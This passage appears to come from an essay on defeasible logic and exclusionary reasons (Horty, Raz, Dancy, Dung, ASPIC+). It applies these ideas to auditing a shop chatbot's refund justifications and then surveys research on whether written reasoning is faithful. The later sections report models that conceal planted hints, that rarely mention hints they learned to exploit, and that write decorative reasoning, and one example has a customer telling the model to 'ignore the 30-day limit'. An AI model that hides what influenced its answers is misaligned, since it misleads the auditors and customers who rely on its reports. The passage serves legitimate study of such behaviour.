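δ₃ = RedDrug → Out(δ₁)
δ₄ = Antidote → Out(δ₃)

BlueDrug means you have taken the drug that makes red things look blue, and RedDrug means you have taken the one that makes everything look red. The object looks red in every case below.

| What you have taken | Proper scenario | Is looking red a reason to think it is red? | Conclusion |
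|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | {δ₁} | Yes | Red |
| BlueDrug | {δ₂} | Yes, but a stronger reason outweighs it | Not red |
| RedDrug | {δ₃} | No | None about the colour |
| RedDrug and Antidote | {δ₁, δ₄} | Yes | Red |

In the third row, {δ₁} fails the test because the drug triggers δ₃, and nothing conflicts with, defeats or excludes δ₃. A reasoner who adds δ₃ then has to give up δ₁. If the reasoner builds the scenario in stages, exclusion has to be checked against the finished scenario, as conflict and defeat are. Otherwise the reasoner would adopt δ₁ at the first stage, before concluding that it is excluded. In the last row, the antidote excludes the default that would have excluded δ₁, so looking red is a reason again.

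An antidote is one of two ways to rescue an undercut reason. In Nair and Horty's example, Rachael undercuts Eric's claim that Tweety is a bird. If Susan tells you that Rachael is unreliable, she undercuts the undercutter. If Susan is more reliable than Rachael and tells you that Eric is reliable, she rebuts the undercutter. You can believe Eric in both cases, but Rachael's word still has some weight only in the second.

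The notation also separates the bribe's two effects on April's application. Bribe → Out(δ) represents the bribe as a reason to disregard δ, the default that treats a Yale degree as a reason to hire. Bribe → ¬Hire represents it as a reason not to hire her. Herbert can now say that he accepts the first and rejects the second.

*Reifying Default Reasons in Justification Logic* (Pandžić, 2019) shows what happens without a device of this kind. In its example, a strong crosswind at an airport is a reason to think that a KLM flight has been delayed, unless the plane can use another runway. Reiter's original logic can represent this exception only by writing it into the rule about crosswinds, like the penguins in the rule about birds. Pandžić's own system names each step of reasoning, and an undercutter denies that the named step supports its conclusion. This needs no priorities, and it lets the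 exception come from a separate rule, as in Horty's logic.

Nair and Horty point out a gap in Horty's treatment. Suppose Eric says that he himself is unreliable. If you rely on his statement, you conclude that you shouldn't rely on it. If you don't rely on it, nothing excludes it, so you should rely on it. The theory has no proper scenario, so Horty's logic gives no result, whereas Pollock's does. Chatbots often create this kind of case by warning users not to rely on what they write, since the warning is also something they write.

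### Colin's promise

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz described the practical counterpart of undercutting. In his example, Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. The school would give the boy an excellent education, but the fees are high, and Colin worries that the decision would undermine public education. He has also promised his wife that he will consider only their son's interests in decisions about the boy's education.

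Raz calls the promise an "exclusionary" reason, meaning a second-order reason to disregard certain other reasons. It does not itself count in favor of the private school. If the school were bad for the boy, the promise would still be in force but would give no reason to choose it.

Horty simplifies the case to two ordinary reasons and the promise:

δ₁ = Education → Send
δ₂ = Undermines → ¬Send
δ₃ = ¬Welfare(δ₂) → Out(δ₂)

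Welfare(δ) means that δ concerns the son's welfare. The last default is an instance of the general pattern ¬Welfare(δ) → Out(δ), which represents the promise and would exclude any other reason unrelated to the son's welfare. Without the promise, δ₁ and δ₂ conflict, and the result is a tie if neither is stronger. The promise makes {δ₁, δ₃} the only proper scenario, so Colin should send his son to the school.

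Raz thought that the excluded reasons still determine what Colin ought to do in a secondary sense, which helps explain why Colin might regret keeping his promise. In Horty's logic, by contrast, an excluded default provides no reason, so Colin has nothing to regret. This seems exactly right for a drug that makes everything look red, but it seems too strong for Colin, since his promise to his wife did not make public education less important.

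It is also unclear what an exclusionary reason forbids. Hatzistavrou (2012), in *Motivation, Reconsideration and Exclusionary Reasons*, distinguishes a "motivational" model, in which Colin must not be moved by the excluded reasons, from a "consideration" model, in which he must not consider them. Some of Raz's critics also attribute the consideration model to him, but Hatzistavrou reads him as holding the motivational one. Under that model, Colin may think about public education as much as he likes, as long as it doesn't affect his choice.

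Horty's definitions don't separate the two models, but anyone who reads a chain of thought has to. Suppose the shop tells its AI system to ignore threats of bad reviews, and the system writes, "The customer threatens a one-star review, which I should disregard." This would violate a strict rule against considering the threat, but not a rule against being moved by it. Deleting the threat, as in the earlier test, would show whether the system had followed the second rule. The motivational model seems better for auditors because it doesn't penalise a system for reporting what it has read.

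Himma argues in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* that, under objective norms of practical reasoning, deliberation never requires exclusionary reasons. He is criticizing Raz's theory of law, in which every mandatory rule is an exclusionary reason that bars people from acting on certain reasons for disobeying it. If Himma is right, the balance of ordinary reasons should always be enough, and Colin's promise would have to affect that balance without excluding any reasons, most obviously by reducing the weight of some of them.

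### Is undercutting an extreme loss of priority?

Horty himself once treated an undercutter as something that lowers another default's priority, in a 2006 draft of an article with the same title as his book. Lowering a default's priority does not by itself undercut it, because priorities in his logic matter only when defaults conflict. Even if "looks red → red" is the weakest default in the theory, a reasoner with no reason to think otherwise will conclude that the object is red. So the draft added a threshold, and a default whose priority falls below it cannot be triggered, even if no other default conflicts with it. If τ marks the threshold, we can write the effect of the second drug as RedDrug → δ₁ < τ.

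This view is attractive because it needs only one idea. Evidence that Eric has poor eyesight weakens his testimony, and on this view evidence that he is blind weakens it further, until it has no weight. In his 2011 seminar, Horty listed several philosophers who hold similar views. Stephen Perry describes an exclusionary reason as the special case in which other reasons get zero weight. Mark Schroeder calls the general claim the "undercutting hypothesis". Horty included his own earlier theory in the list and then argued against it.

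His argument is that the threshold view has an unwanted consequence. If a default is below the threshold, every weaker default must be below it too. Horty calls this downward closure, and tests it with a theory that has two interpretations:

δ₁ = A → P
δ₂ = B → ¬P
δ₃ = C → Out(δ₂)
δ₁ < δ₂ < δ₃

In one interpretation, three mathematicians differ in reliability. The least reliable says he has proved a conjecture. A more reliable one says she has disproved it. The most reliable says the second is too unreliable to trust. In that case you shouldn't trust the first either, so downward closure seems right.

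In the other interpretation, a Captain orders a soldier to do something, a Major orders him not to, and a Colonel tells him to ignore the Major. The soldier should obey the Captain. The Colonel has set aside one order, and it would be strange if that also cancelled every order from an officer below the Major.

With Out, the theory has one proper scenario, {δ₁, δ₃}, which is the right result in the officers example. For the mathematicians, Horty adds downward closure, (Out(δ) ∧ δ′ < δ) ⇒ Out(δ′), to the facts. The only proper scenario is then {δ₃}, which gives no conclusion about the conjecture. On the threshold view, the soldier's case would have this result too.

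A defender of the threshold could reply that the Colonel's order may push the Major's order below the Captain's, so that the Captain's order can stay above the threshold. Horty's example rules this out by including δ₁ < δ₂ among the facts, which makes sense if the ranking reflects military rank, because the Major still outranks the Captain. The defender could distinguish an officer's rank from the weight of a particular order. That answers the objection, but the view then needs two rankings, and Out(δ₂) does everything the second ranking does for the soldier more simply. In the context of legal precedent, Robert Mullins has compared excluding reasons with reprioritising them.

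Pollock treated undercutting and rebutting as separate kinds of defeat and argued that together they were enough to describe every case. He never held the threshold view. Horty agrees that undercutting is not a matter of weight, but he counts only rebutting as defeat and treats undercutting as a failure of triggering. In most examples this is only a difference in classification, but it becomes a real disagreement when the undercutter is the weaker reason.

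Suppose Rachael is less reliable than Eric. If she contradicts him about Tweety, his word prevails. Pollock's and Horty's definitions differ on whether she can undercut him by saying that he is unreliable. On Pollock's definition, as Prakken and Horty set it out, she can't, because a defeater must be at least as strong as its target, whether it rebuts or undercuts. On Horty's definition she can, because exclusion doesn't depend on priority.

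Pollock's argument rests on his view that a belief unjustified by a low standard of evidence must also be unjustified by any higher one. This view fails if weak reasons can undercut strong ones. Suppose that by a low standard you listen to both Eric and Rachael. She undercuts him, so you have no justified belief about Tweety. By a higher standard, you stop listening to Rachael, so nothing undercuts Eric and you gain a justified belief that Tweety is a bird.

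Horty accepts this result, citing the different standards of legal evidence and using a jailhouse informant as his example. To fill in the details, suppose the informant says that an eyewitness is a habitual liar. A detective might reasonably hesitate to believe the eyewitness, while a court that refuses to hear informants would not have that reason for doubt. Thomason finds the same thing elsewhere in Horty's book and calls it paradoxical, since a sceptic who refuses to use weak defaults may be forced to believe things that a less sceptical person would reject. The courtroom example is still convincing, because strict standards exclude objections as well as evidence.

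Still, a Captain should not be able to cancel a Colonel's order by telling the soldiers to ignore it. Horty's tentative suggestion is to let strong defaults protect themselves. The Captain's and the Colonel's orders become

δ₁ = A → Out(δ₂)
δ₂ = B → P ∧ ¬Out(δ₂)
δ₁ < δ₂

By Horty's definitions, {δ₁} and {δ₂} are both proper scenarios, though he gives only {δ₂}. If the soldier relies on the Captain's order, the Colonel's order is excluded and so no longer triggered, and an untriggered default cannot defeat anything. We can fix this by leaving the Colonel's order as B → P and putting the protection from exclusion in a separate default, δ₃ = B → ¬Out(δ₂), which is also stronger than δ₁. The Captain's order doesn't exclude δ₃, so δ₃ can defeat it, and {δ₂, δ₃} is the only proper scenario.

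The same problem arises when a customer tells the shop's model to "ignore the 30-day limit". If the model gives customers' instructions any weight, and nothing protects the shop's policy, a weak reason can exclude a strong one. Ranking the shop above the customer would not help, because the customer's instruction doesn't compete with the policy over whether to give the refund.

*Variable Priorities and Exclusionary Reasons in Input/Output Logic* (2018) compares Horty's theory with two rivals and finds Horty's broader, because it covers reasoning about how strong each reason is as well as about which reasons to consider.

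### Dancy's holism and Horty's reply

Jonathan Dancy uses examples like these to argue for a much larger conclusion, that moral judgment doesn't depend on general principles. He is the best-known defender of this view, which is called particularism. His argument starts from holism about reasons, the claim that a fact can be a reason for an act in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to her. But if you discover that she stole it from the library, Dancy thinks you have no reason at all to return it to her, rather than a reason outweighed by a better one to take it to the library.

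In outline, the argument runs as follows. A principle such as "return what you borrow" implies that borrowing always counts in favour of returning. Holism implies that no consideration is guaranteed to count the same way everywhere, so this principle and all others of that form are false. If morality rested on such principles, their falsity would undermine it. But people manage to make moral judgments, so morality must rest on something else.

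Horty accepts holism and rejects the conclusion. The table of drugs shows why. The same four defaults apply in every row, and all of them are general. Yet looking red is a reason to think the object is red in three rows and no reason in the other. For the stolen book, two general defaults are enough:

δ₁ = Borrowed → Return
δ₂ = Stolen → Out(δ₁)

Borrowing a book is a reason to return it, unless the book is stolen. The defaults are the same in both cases, but different ones are triggered, and on Horty's account the triggered defaults determine what the reasons are. Dancy is therefore wrong to assume that a general principle must make a consideration count the same way every time, which is true of rules without exceptions but not of defaults.

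Dancy could object that the table gets one of his examples wrong. He imagines a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red, and he claims that looking red is then no reason to believe that something is red. In the table, looking red is still a reason after BlueDrug, but it is outweighed. Anyone who shares Dancy's intuition can add the default BlueDrug → Out(δ₁). The conclusion is still that the object is not red, so the two versions differ only in what the reasons were. The logic can express either view, but it can't establish which is right.

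Parent has strengthened Horty's reply with a second source of holism, obligations that arise only when someone has violated another obligation. The same choice arises for rules about belief. Knoks, in *Epistemic conflicts and the form of epistemic rules*, considers rules such as "if you perceive that X, you ought to believe that X", which sometimes conflict with equally plausible rules about testimony. He explores two responses in a simple defeasible logic. One is to add an unless-clause to each rule, listing the circumstances in which the rule doesn't apply. The other is to treat the rules as contributory, so that each counts towards a verdict without settling it. Horty's defaults are contributory, with their exceptions stated in separate rules.

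Horty's reply shows that holism and general principles are compatible, but not that anyone could write down a set of defaults that gets every case right. A particularist can still say that the exceptions have exceptions without end. Thomason describes Horty's position as a more moderate version of Dancy's approach, which seems fair, since a reasoner who uses defaults must expect to keep adding to them.

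Someone who wants to check a chatbot's reasons needs Horty to be right at least about ordinary refunds. If no general default connected broken goods with refunds, "the kettle arrived broken" would imply nothing about whether the next customer should get a refund for a broken toaster. But holism also gives a model an easy excuse. It might refuse a refund for the toaster and, when asked why, explain that the shop had sold the toaster for spare parts. That may be a good excluder, but an auditor who accepts every excluder offered after the fact will never catch an inconsistency. It is better for the auditor to treat the excuse as a default too, and test whether the model also refuses a refund for a broken kettle that the shop sold for parts.

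## How reasons combine, and other formal models

The kettle justification has one reason on each side. Suppose it had instead been, "The request came late, but the kettle arrived broken and the customer has shopped here for ten years, so I recommend a refund." This might mean that neither reason for the refund is enough alone but the two together are. Horty's priorities can't express this, because a ranking shows which defaults are stronger but not by how much. Logicians use the term "accrual" for the way several reasons for the same conclusion combine in strength.

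### Max and his aunts

Nair and Horty give the example of Max, whose distant relative is getting married at an inconvenient time of year. Max would not make the trip to see only his aunt Olive, or only his aunt Petunia, but he would make it to see both.

δ₁ = Inconvenient → ¬Go
δ₂ = Olive → Go
δ₃ = Petunia → Go
δ₂ < δ₁ and δ₃ < δ₁

If both aunts are going, the facts trigger all three defaults. Since δ₁ defeats δ₂ and δ₃, and nothing defeats δ₁, the only proper scenario is {δ₁}. Max stays at home, which is the wrong answer. Horty's refined definition of defeat gives the same result, because it allows several defaults to defeat another together only if each is stronger than the one they defeat, as the Major's and the Colonel's orders were each stronger than the Captain's.

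If reasons have weights, the case is easy, because the second aunt tips the balance. Nair and Horty think accrual is the most powerful argument for treating reasons this way. They also see evidence against it, because Sartre's student apparently has reasons that can't be compared with each other, whereas any two weights can be.

One repair is to add a default for the combination, δ₄ = Olive ∧ Petunia → Go, and rank it above δ₁. Max then goes to the wedding. Pollock handled such cases this way, treating the combined reason as independent of its parts. Nair and Horty find it hard to believe that Max's reason to see both aunts has nothing to do with his reasons to see each of them. The repair can also require a very large number of defaults, since ten reasons for the same conclusion have 1,013 combinations of two or more, and each would need its own place in the ranking. An auditor who may add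 combined defaults freely can also make almost any recommendation look well formed.

The alternative is to derive the combined reason and its strength from the parts, but nobody has a general rule for doing this. As Dancy points out, two reasons that are supposedly on the same side may work against each other. For example, suppose one symptom suggests a disease that Drug A treats, and another suggests a different disease that Drug A also treats. Each symptom is a reason to give the drug, but the two together may suggest a third disease, for which Drug A is the wrong treatment.

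Reasons can also overlap. If a kettle arrived broken and doesn't boil water because of the damage, the second fact adds little to the first as a reason for a refund. A method that just added the weights of the two reasons would count the damage twice. Nair and Horty knew of no successful account of which reasons combine and how strong the result is.

### Weakening one reason or strengthening another

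Some considerations change the strength of a reason without removing it. In another of Nair and Horty's examples, Eric and Susan are looking at Tweety from a distance. Eric says that Tweety is a bird, and Susan says that he isn't. If Rachael tells you that Eric has poor eyesight, she weakens your reason to believe him. If she tells you instead that Susan has excellent eyesight, she strengthens your reason to believe Susan and leaves your reason to believe Eric as strong as it was. You may end up believing Susan in either case.

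Horty's logic can represent both of Rachael's remarks as reasons for a priority. But if δ₁ is the default about Eric's word and δ₂ the one about Susan's, both remarks support the same conclusion, δ₁ < δ₂, and the difference between them disappears. The difference matters if Susan leaves and Tom, whose eyesight is average, says that Tweety is not a bird. If Eric has poor eyesight, you should believe Tom. If you know only that Susan's eyesight is excellent, Eric and Tom may still be tied. You could add a separate priority for Tom, but then you would need one for every further witness too.

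A shop's model might refuse a late refund request for a damaged item because the damage is only a scratch, or because the request came a year late. The scratch weakens the customer's reason for a refund, so it should also make a refund less likely when the request is on time but the receipt is missing. The year's delay has no such implication. An auditor who records only that lateness outweighed the damage will miss this difference.

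### Weighing sets of reasons

Reason-Based Logic, which Jaap Hage began and Bart Verheij helped to develop, compares whole sets of reasons. Verheij (1996), in *Rules, Reasons, Arguments*, introduces it with a couple, John and Mary, who are planning a picnic. John's father, a farmer for over twenty years, expects rain. The sky is cloudless. The couple decide that the sky is the stronger reason, which the logic writes as

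Outweighs({cloudless_sky}, {belief_father(rainy_day)}, ¬rainy_day).

The national weather report also predicts rain, but it is bad at predicting local weather, so an exclusionary reason removes it from consideration. If the report had been reliable, the couple might have decided that the reasons provided by the forecast and the father together outweighed the one provided by the sky. For Max, we can say that {Olive, Petunia} outweighs {Inconvenient}, although neither {Olive} nor {Petunia} does so alone.

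A conclusion follows if the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against it and the reasoner has overlooked none of the reasons against it. In the logic, two sets of reasons cannot outweigh each other, and any non-empty set outweighs the empty set. Whoever writes the premises has to supply the other comparisons. With three reasons on each side, there are 49 pairs of non-empty sets to compare.

Verheij allows the reasoner to overlook reasons *for* the conclusion, arguing that if some of them are enough, more can only help. The two symptoms are a counterexample, since the second one undermines the case for the drug. To handle this case, someone has to add an exclusionary reason or a separate reason against giving the drug, so the logic can describe the interaction but doesn't predict it.

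Verheij also treats applying a rule as an act that one can have reasons not to perform. On the way to the picnic, John and Mary hear a reliable local forecast of rain. They refuse to conclude that it will rain, because that conclusion would spoil their trip. In the logic, this reason can outweigh the usual reason for applying the rule, so their reasoning is well formed even though it is wishful thinking.

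### Arguments and attacks

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a much more abstract approach, which ignores what arguments say and keeps only which of them attack which. A framework is a pair (A, R), where A is a set of arguments and R is the attack relation. Take three arguments about the kettle:

- a: The shop should refund the kettle because it arrived broken.
- b: The damage doesn't count, because a photograph shows the customer dropping the kettle.
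- c: The photograph shows a different kettle.

Here c attacks b, and b attacks a. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. The most cautious way to decide what to accept is to start with nothing and repeatedly collect the arguments that the current set defends. Writing F(S) for the arguments that S defends:

F(∅) = {c}
F({c}) = {a, c}
F({a, c}) = {a, c}

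Nothing attacks c, so even the empty set defends it. Since c attacks b, c defends a. The process then stops, and the accepted set is {a, c}, which Dung calls the grounded extension.

Suppose the shop replies that the photograph does show this kettle, so that b and c attack each other. Now every argument has an attacker and the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defines less cautious sets called preferred extensions, which are the maximal sets that contain no internal attacks and defend all their members. Here there are two, {a, c} and {b}, so the reasoner faces the same choice as with Nixon's two scenarios.

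In Dung's frameworks, each attack comes from a single argument, so they can't directly represent two arguments that succeed together where each would fail alone. Some researchers have concluded that such accrual is incompatible with his theory, but *On the Graded Acceptability of Arguments in Abstract and Instantiated Argumentation* (2018) shows that the theory can accommodate a simple form of it based on counting. However, counting alone doesn't distinguish two independent objections from one objection worded in two ways.

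ASPIC+ constructs the attacks that a Dung framework takes as given. Modgil and Prakken (2018) extend it into a general framework for argumentation with preferences. The user supplies premises, strict rules (which have no exceptions), defeasible rules like Horty's defaults, and preferences. An argument chains premises and rules together. One argument can attack another by denying a premise, by contradicting the conclusion of a defeasible rule, or by undercutting the rule itself. Preferences can block the first two kinds of attack if the attacker is weaker, but they normally can't block undercutting, which agrees with Horty rather than Pollock. The arguments and the successful attacks then form a Dung framework.

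ASPIC+ also leaves the user to decide how the strength of a chain depends on its links. Suppose the courier's records suggest that the kettle arrived broken, and a broken kettle calls for a refund, but the request was late. Rank the rules in this order, weakest first:

1. records → broken
2. late → no refund
3. broken → refund

The refund wins if the last rule in each argument determines its strength, but the refusal wins if the weakest rule does. Horty's definitions give the refund, because "late → no refund" never competes with the rule about the records. The choice between the last rule and the weakest rule can decide whether a ten-step chain of thought counts as well formed. It has to be made explicitly by anyone using ASPIC+ to check a chain of thought, build a benchmark for language models, or build a system that reasons alongside them.

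ASPIC+ in its usual form does not combine arguments for the same conclusion. Prakken (2019) adapts it to do so in *Modelling Accrual of Arguments in ASPIC+* and applies the result to legal reasoning. His later paper, *Argument Accrual, ASPIC+ and BAFs*, examines how well this version can be represented in simpler frameworks that record both support and attack between arguments.

Default justification logic, which handled the delayed KLM flight, includes reasons in its formulas. In Pandžić (2022), *A logic of defeasible argumentation*, t : F means that the reason t justifies F. If t justifies F, and u justifies "if F then G", then the combined term u·t justifies G, so the term records the steps that led to the conclusion. In the example of a table that looks red, R stands for "it looks red" and T for "it is red". From t : R, a default step gives (u·t) : T, relying on u : (R → T). A rebutter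 is a reason for ¬T, and an undercutter, such as red lighting, is a reason for ¬[u : (R → T)].

The logic also has a sum operation: if t justifies F, so does t + u, just as a volume of an encyclopedia still supports a claim when you put another volume beside it. The sum doesn't model accrual, because t + u is no stronger than t. Pandžić shows that a large class of Dung's frameworks corresponds to theories in his logic. The logic suits arguments whose individual steps matter more than their weights.

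### Asking a model for its weights

None of these formalisms determines how strong a reason is. But researchers can measure how much a consideration changes a language model's choices and compare that with the weight stated in the model's justification.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, weights of a known size. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as a Macbeth who is buying a condo, and gave each one five random weights between −100 and 100 for attributes like ceiling height. A decision-maker always chose the option with the higher total

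Σ ωᵢxᵢ,

where ωᵢ is the weight of attribute i and xᵢ is the option's score on it. The researchers trained each model on 50 choices per decision-maker without ever showing it the weights. They then estimated the weights behind its choices between new options. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model.

In separate conversations, where the models could not see their earlier choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models could not guess the weights from common sense, because Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The stated weights correlated with the measured ones at 0.54 and 0.50. For models without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

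Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for decision-makers whose weights the models had not practised reporting. For new characters, where the models had to rely on their existing ideas about what such a character would want, the training raised the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The best figure Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80.

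So a model can have weights that it reports fairly well, though a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation. Correlation is also a lenient measure, because a model that reported every weight exactly 50 too high would still score a perfect 1, even though those weights would often predict the wrong choice. The experiment trained the models to add up reasons, so it can't show whether they would do so without that training. The estimates for the new characters also assume addition, so they would miss overlaps like the one in the kettle example.

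Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of models whose internals researchers can inspect. Models of every size learned to make the choices, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, learned to report the new weights accurately. Early in training, this model's choices already correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its own choices at only 0.25. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report.

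An accurate report might still be unrelated to the process it describes. To test for a connection, Atkinson and colleagues measured how much each part of the trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns on a scale where identical patterns score 1 and unrelated ones 0. The average was 0.34 for 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 for 32 that didn't. This suggests that the accurate models' reports and choices partly share a cause. But the two groups' scores overlap, so the test can't establish this for an individual model, and an accurate model with a low score may have reported its weights correctly in some other way.

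Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that the reports in the 2025 experiment may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from the model monitoring its decisions as it makes them. An auditor can use stored self-knowledge as long as it is accurate, but it may go out of date. For example, if a shop adds an instruction to be strict about deadlines, the model's choices could change while its description of them stays the same.

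### What 64 coin tosses are worth

Coin tosses are about the simplest case of accrual, since each toss is independent evidence and the correct way to combine them is to count. Li, Wu and colleagues used them to test nine openly available models with 8 to 397 billion parameters in *Same Answer, Different Future* (November 2026). They distinguish what a belief predicts from its weight, the number of new observations it is worth. One head in two tosses and twenty in forty both suggest a fair coin, but the next toss should change the first estimate much more.

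A model saw 64 tosses, either written out or summarised as a count of heads and tails. It then saw 16 new tosses and estimated the coin's chance of heads. Li and colleagues fitted the estimates to

p = c + aπ + Sκ,

where π is the share of heads in the old evidence, κ is the share in the new, and a and S measure how much each affects the answer. The old evidence is then worth w = 16a/S new tosses. For an ideal reasoner w is 64, however the evidence is presented.

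Across the nine models, the written-out tosses were worth between 20 and 53 tosses, and the summary between 9 and 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. The results also depended on the wording of the question. In the 397-billion-parameter model, the same summary was worth 9 tosses when the question was about the expected number of heads in the next hundred, and 25 when it was about the chance of heads on the next toss. Among the commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the full list.

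Li and colleagues suggest that the openly available models keep no running count of their evidence and instead recalculate its weight from the text each time. If so, these models may have no single weight to report. A shop's model might treat the sentence "twelve customers complained about this kettle" differently from the twelve complaints themselves, so a test of its stated weights should keep the wording fixed. But evidence about a coin is very different from reasons for a refund, and the study leaves open whether a model could predict how far new evidence would move it.

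Written reasoning removed most of the discrepancy. When three of the openly available models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new tosses and answered from the total. The 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 in either form. The answers followed the written total even when the model had miscounted.

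## How the faithfulness of written reasoning is measured

When the coin-tossing models miscounted, their answers matched the miscount, which is good evidence that they used their written totals. Researchers look for such evidence in four main ways. They plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model reports using it, damage the reasoning text, edit the facts in the question, or alter the network's internal state while it runs. These are all interventions, controlled changes that show whether the output depends on what was changed.

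### Planted hints

Miles Turpin and colleagues began this work in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They subtly biased multiple-choice prompts, for example by reordering the options in the prompt's examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. Barez and colleagues report that the models often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed reasoning for the wrong answer that never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

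A hint test puts the same question to a model with and without a hint. If the answer changes to the hinted one, the hint presumably caused the change and should appear in the written reasoning. The score is the proportion of these cases in which it does. Cases where the answer stays the same don't count, because the reasoning need not include a hint that had no effect.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to questions from two standard tests, MMLU (57 academic subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young (2026) points out in *Lie to Me* that the reasoning that concealed a hint tended to be longer than the reasoning that admitted it, so length is not a sign of honesty. Chen and colleagues also found that when a model learned to exploit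 hints through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem to which the experimenters had added "the answer is 4". The model wrote out several steps, got a cosine of 0.8, stated that 4/5 is also 0.8, and concluded that the answer was 4. Those steps had little effect on the output, according to an analysis of what had influenced it.

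Young ran the six kinds of hint on 12 openly available models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 of them. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The models least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%), followed by sycophancy hints (53.9%), which exploit a model's tendency to agree with people. The threat of a one-star review resembles a sycophancy hint, so a shop may not see it mentioned in the justification.

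A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. The gap may also arise because final answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning and omit most of it. It matters either way, because the final answer is often the only part a customer sees.

Whether a model mentions a hint may also depend on whether the hint is helpful or harmful. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Written reasoning like this seems to flag problems, which is useful, but it doesn't give a full account of what influenced the model.

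Deciding whether a piece of reasoning "acknowledges" a hint is also difficult. In earlier work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) used a language model as the judge and checked it by hand. The model agreed with their manual labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. A ten-point difference between two published rates may therefore come from how the reasoning was classified rather than from the models being tested.

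Hint tests can detect only the influences that the experimenter planted. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) instead looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary prompts, by checking whether the written steps could have led to the answer. Barez and colleagues illustrate one of these findings with the triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is 16 cm, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides and gets the right perimeter. The written steps give 33 cm instead of 30, so the model must have corrected the error without writing the correction down. On problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, models occasionally made unsound leaps and still reached the correct solution.

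### Damaging the reasoning text

Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) altered the reasoning that Claude models had written, while keeping the question the same. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and then let the model answer. If the answer stays the same after half the reasoning is removed, the model probably didn't need that half. If an inserted mistake doesn't change the answer, the model probably isn't following the steps. Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording carries information that a reader would miss. How much the models depended on their reasoning varied greatly from task to task.

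Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied a version of this to 16 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus and OpenAI's o4-mini. They removed one sentence of reasoning at a time and recorded how often the answer changed, which they call necessity. They also showed the model each sentence alone and recorded how often it still reached the answer, which they call sufficiency. Their score for each model and task is

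necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

Claude Opus wrote careful diagnoses for 486 medical questions, but removing any one step changed its answer less than 2% of the time. When models classified short film reviews as positive or negative, GPT-5.4 scored 0.1% on necessity and 98.2% on sufficiency, while o4-mini scored 88.3% and 1.6%. Basu and Chakraborty call GPT-5.4's reasoning decorative and o4-mini's genuine. Kimi-K2.5 shows a third pattern, which they call scaffolding. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 2% to 96% when it could write out its reasoning, but removing a single step changed the answer only about 1% of the time.

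The Kimi result arises because a capable reader can restore a deleted line such as "25 + 144 = 169" from the lines on either side. The label "decorative" is harder to accept. Suppose a reviewer calls a film slow, badly acted and far too long, and the model cites all three complaints. Each complaint is enough for a negative verdict on its own, so deleting one doesn't change the verdict. A perfectly faithful justification of this kind would therefore have a necessity near 0 and a sufficiency near 100%. The score treats this redundancy as a fault, whereas McCain's definition of basing had to accommodate redundant causes.

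A high score can also be misleading. Shuffling the sentences in o4-mini's reasoning about the film reviews changed the answer 91% of the time. The order in which a film's faults are listed should hardly affect whether the review is negative, so the test may partly measure how easily tampering with the text disrupts the model's reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty also found that the models with high scores were more susceptible to sycophancy, which fits this reading.

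In an attempt to make one model's steps matter more, it was told to explain why each step was necessary. The average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. A company that asks its model for a fuller justification may similarly get more text without the model's answer depending more on it.

### Editing the question

In another family of tests, the experimenter changes the facts given to the model and compares the effect on the answer with what the explanation cites. The two edited versions of the kettle message, one with a working kettle and one without the threat, are tests of this kind. In an early form, Pepa Atanasova and colleagues (2023) inserted words that reversed a model's prediction and checked whether its explanation mentioned them.

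Matton and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, generalise the idea from single words to concepts, such as the condition of the kettle or the tone of the message. For a question x and each concept C, they compare two quantities:

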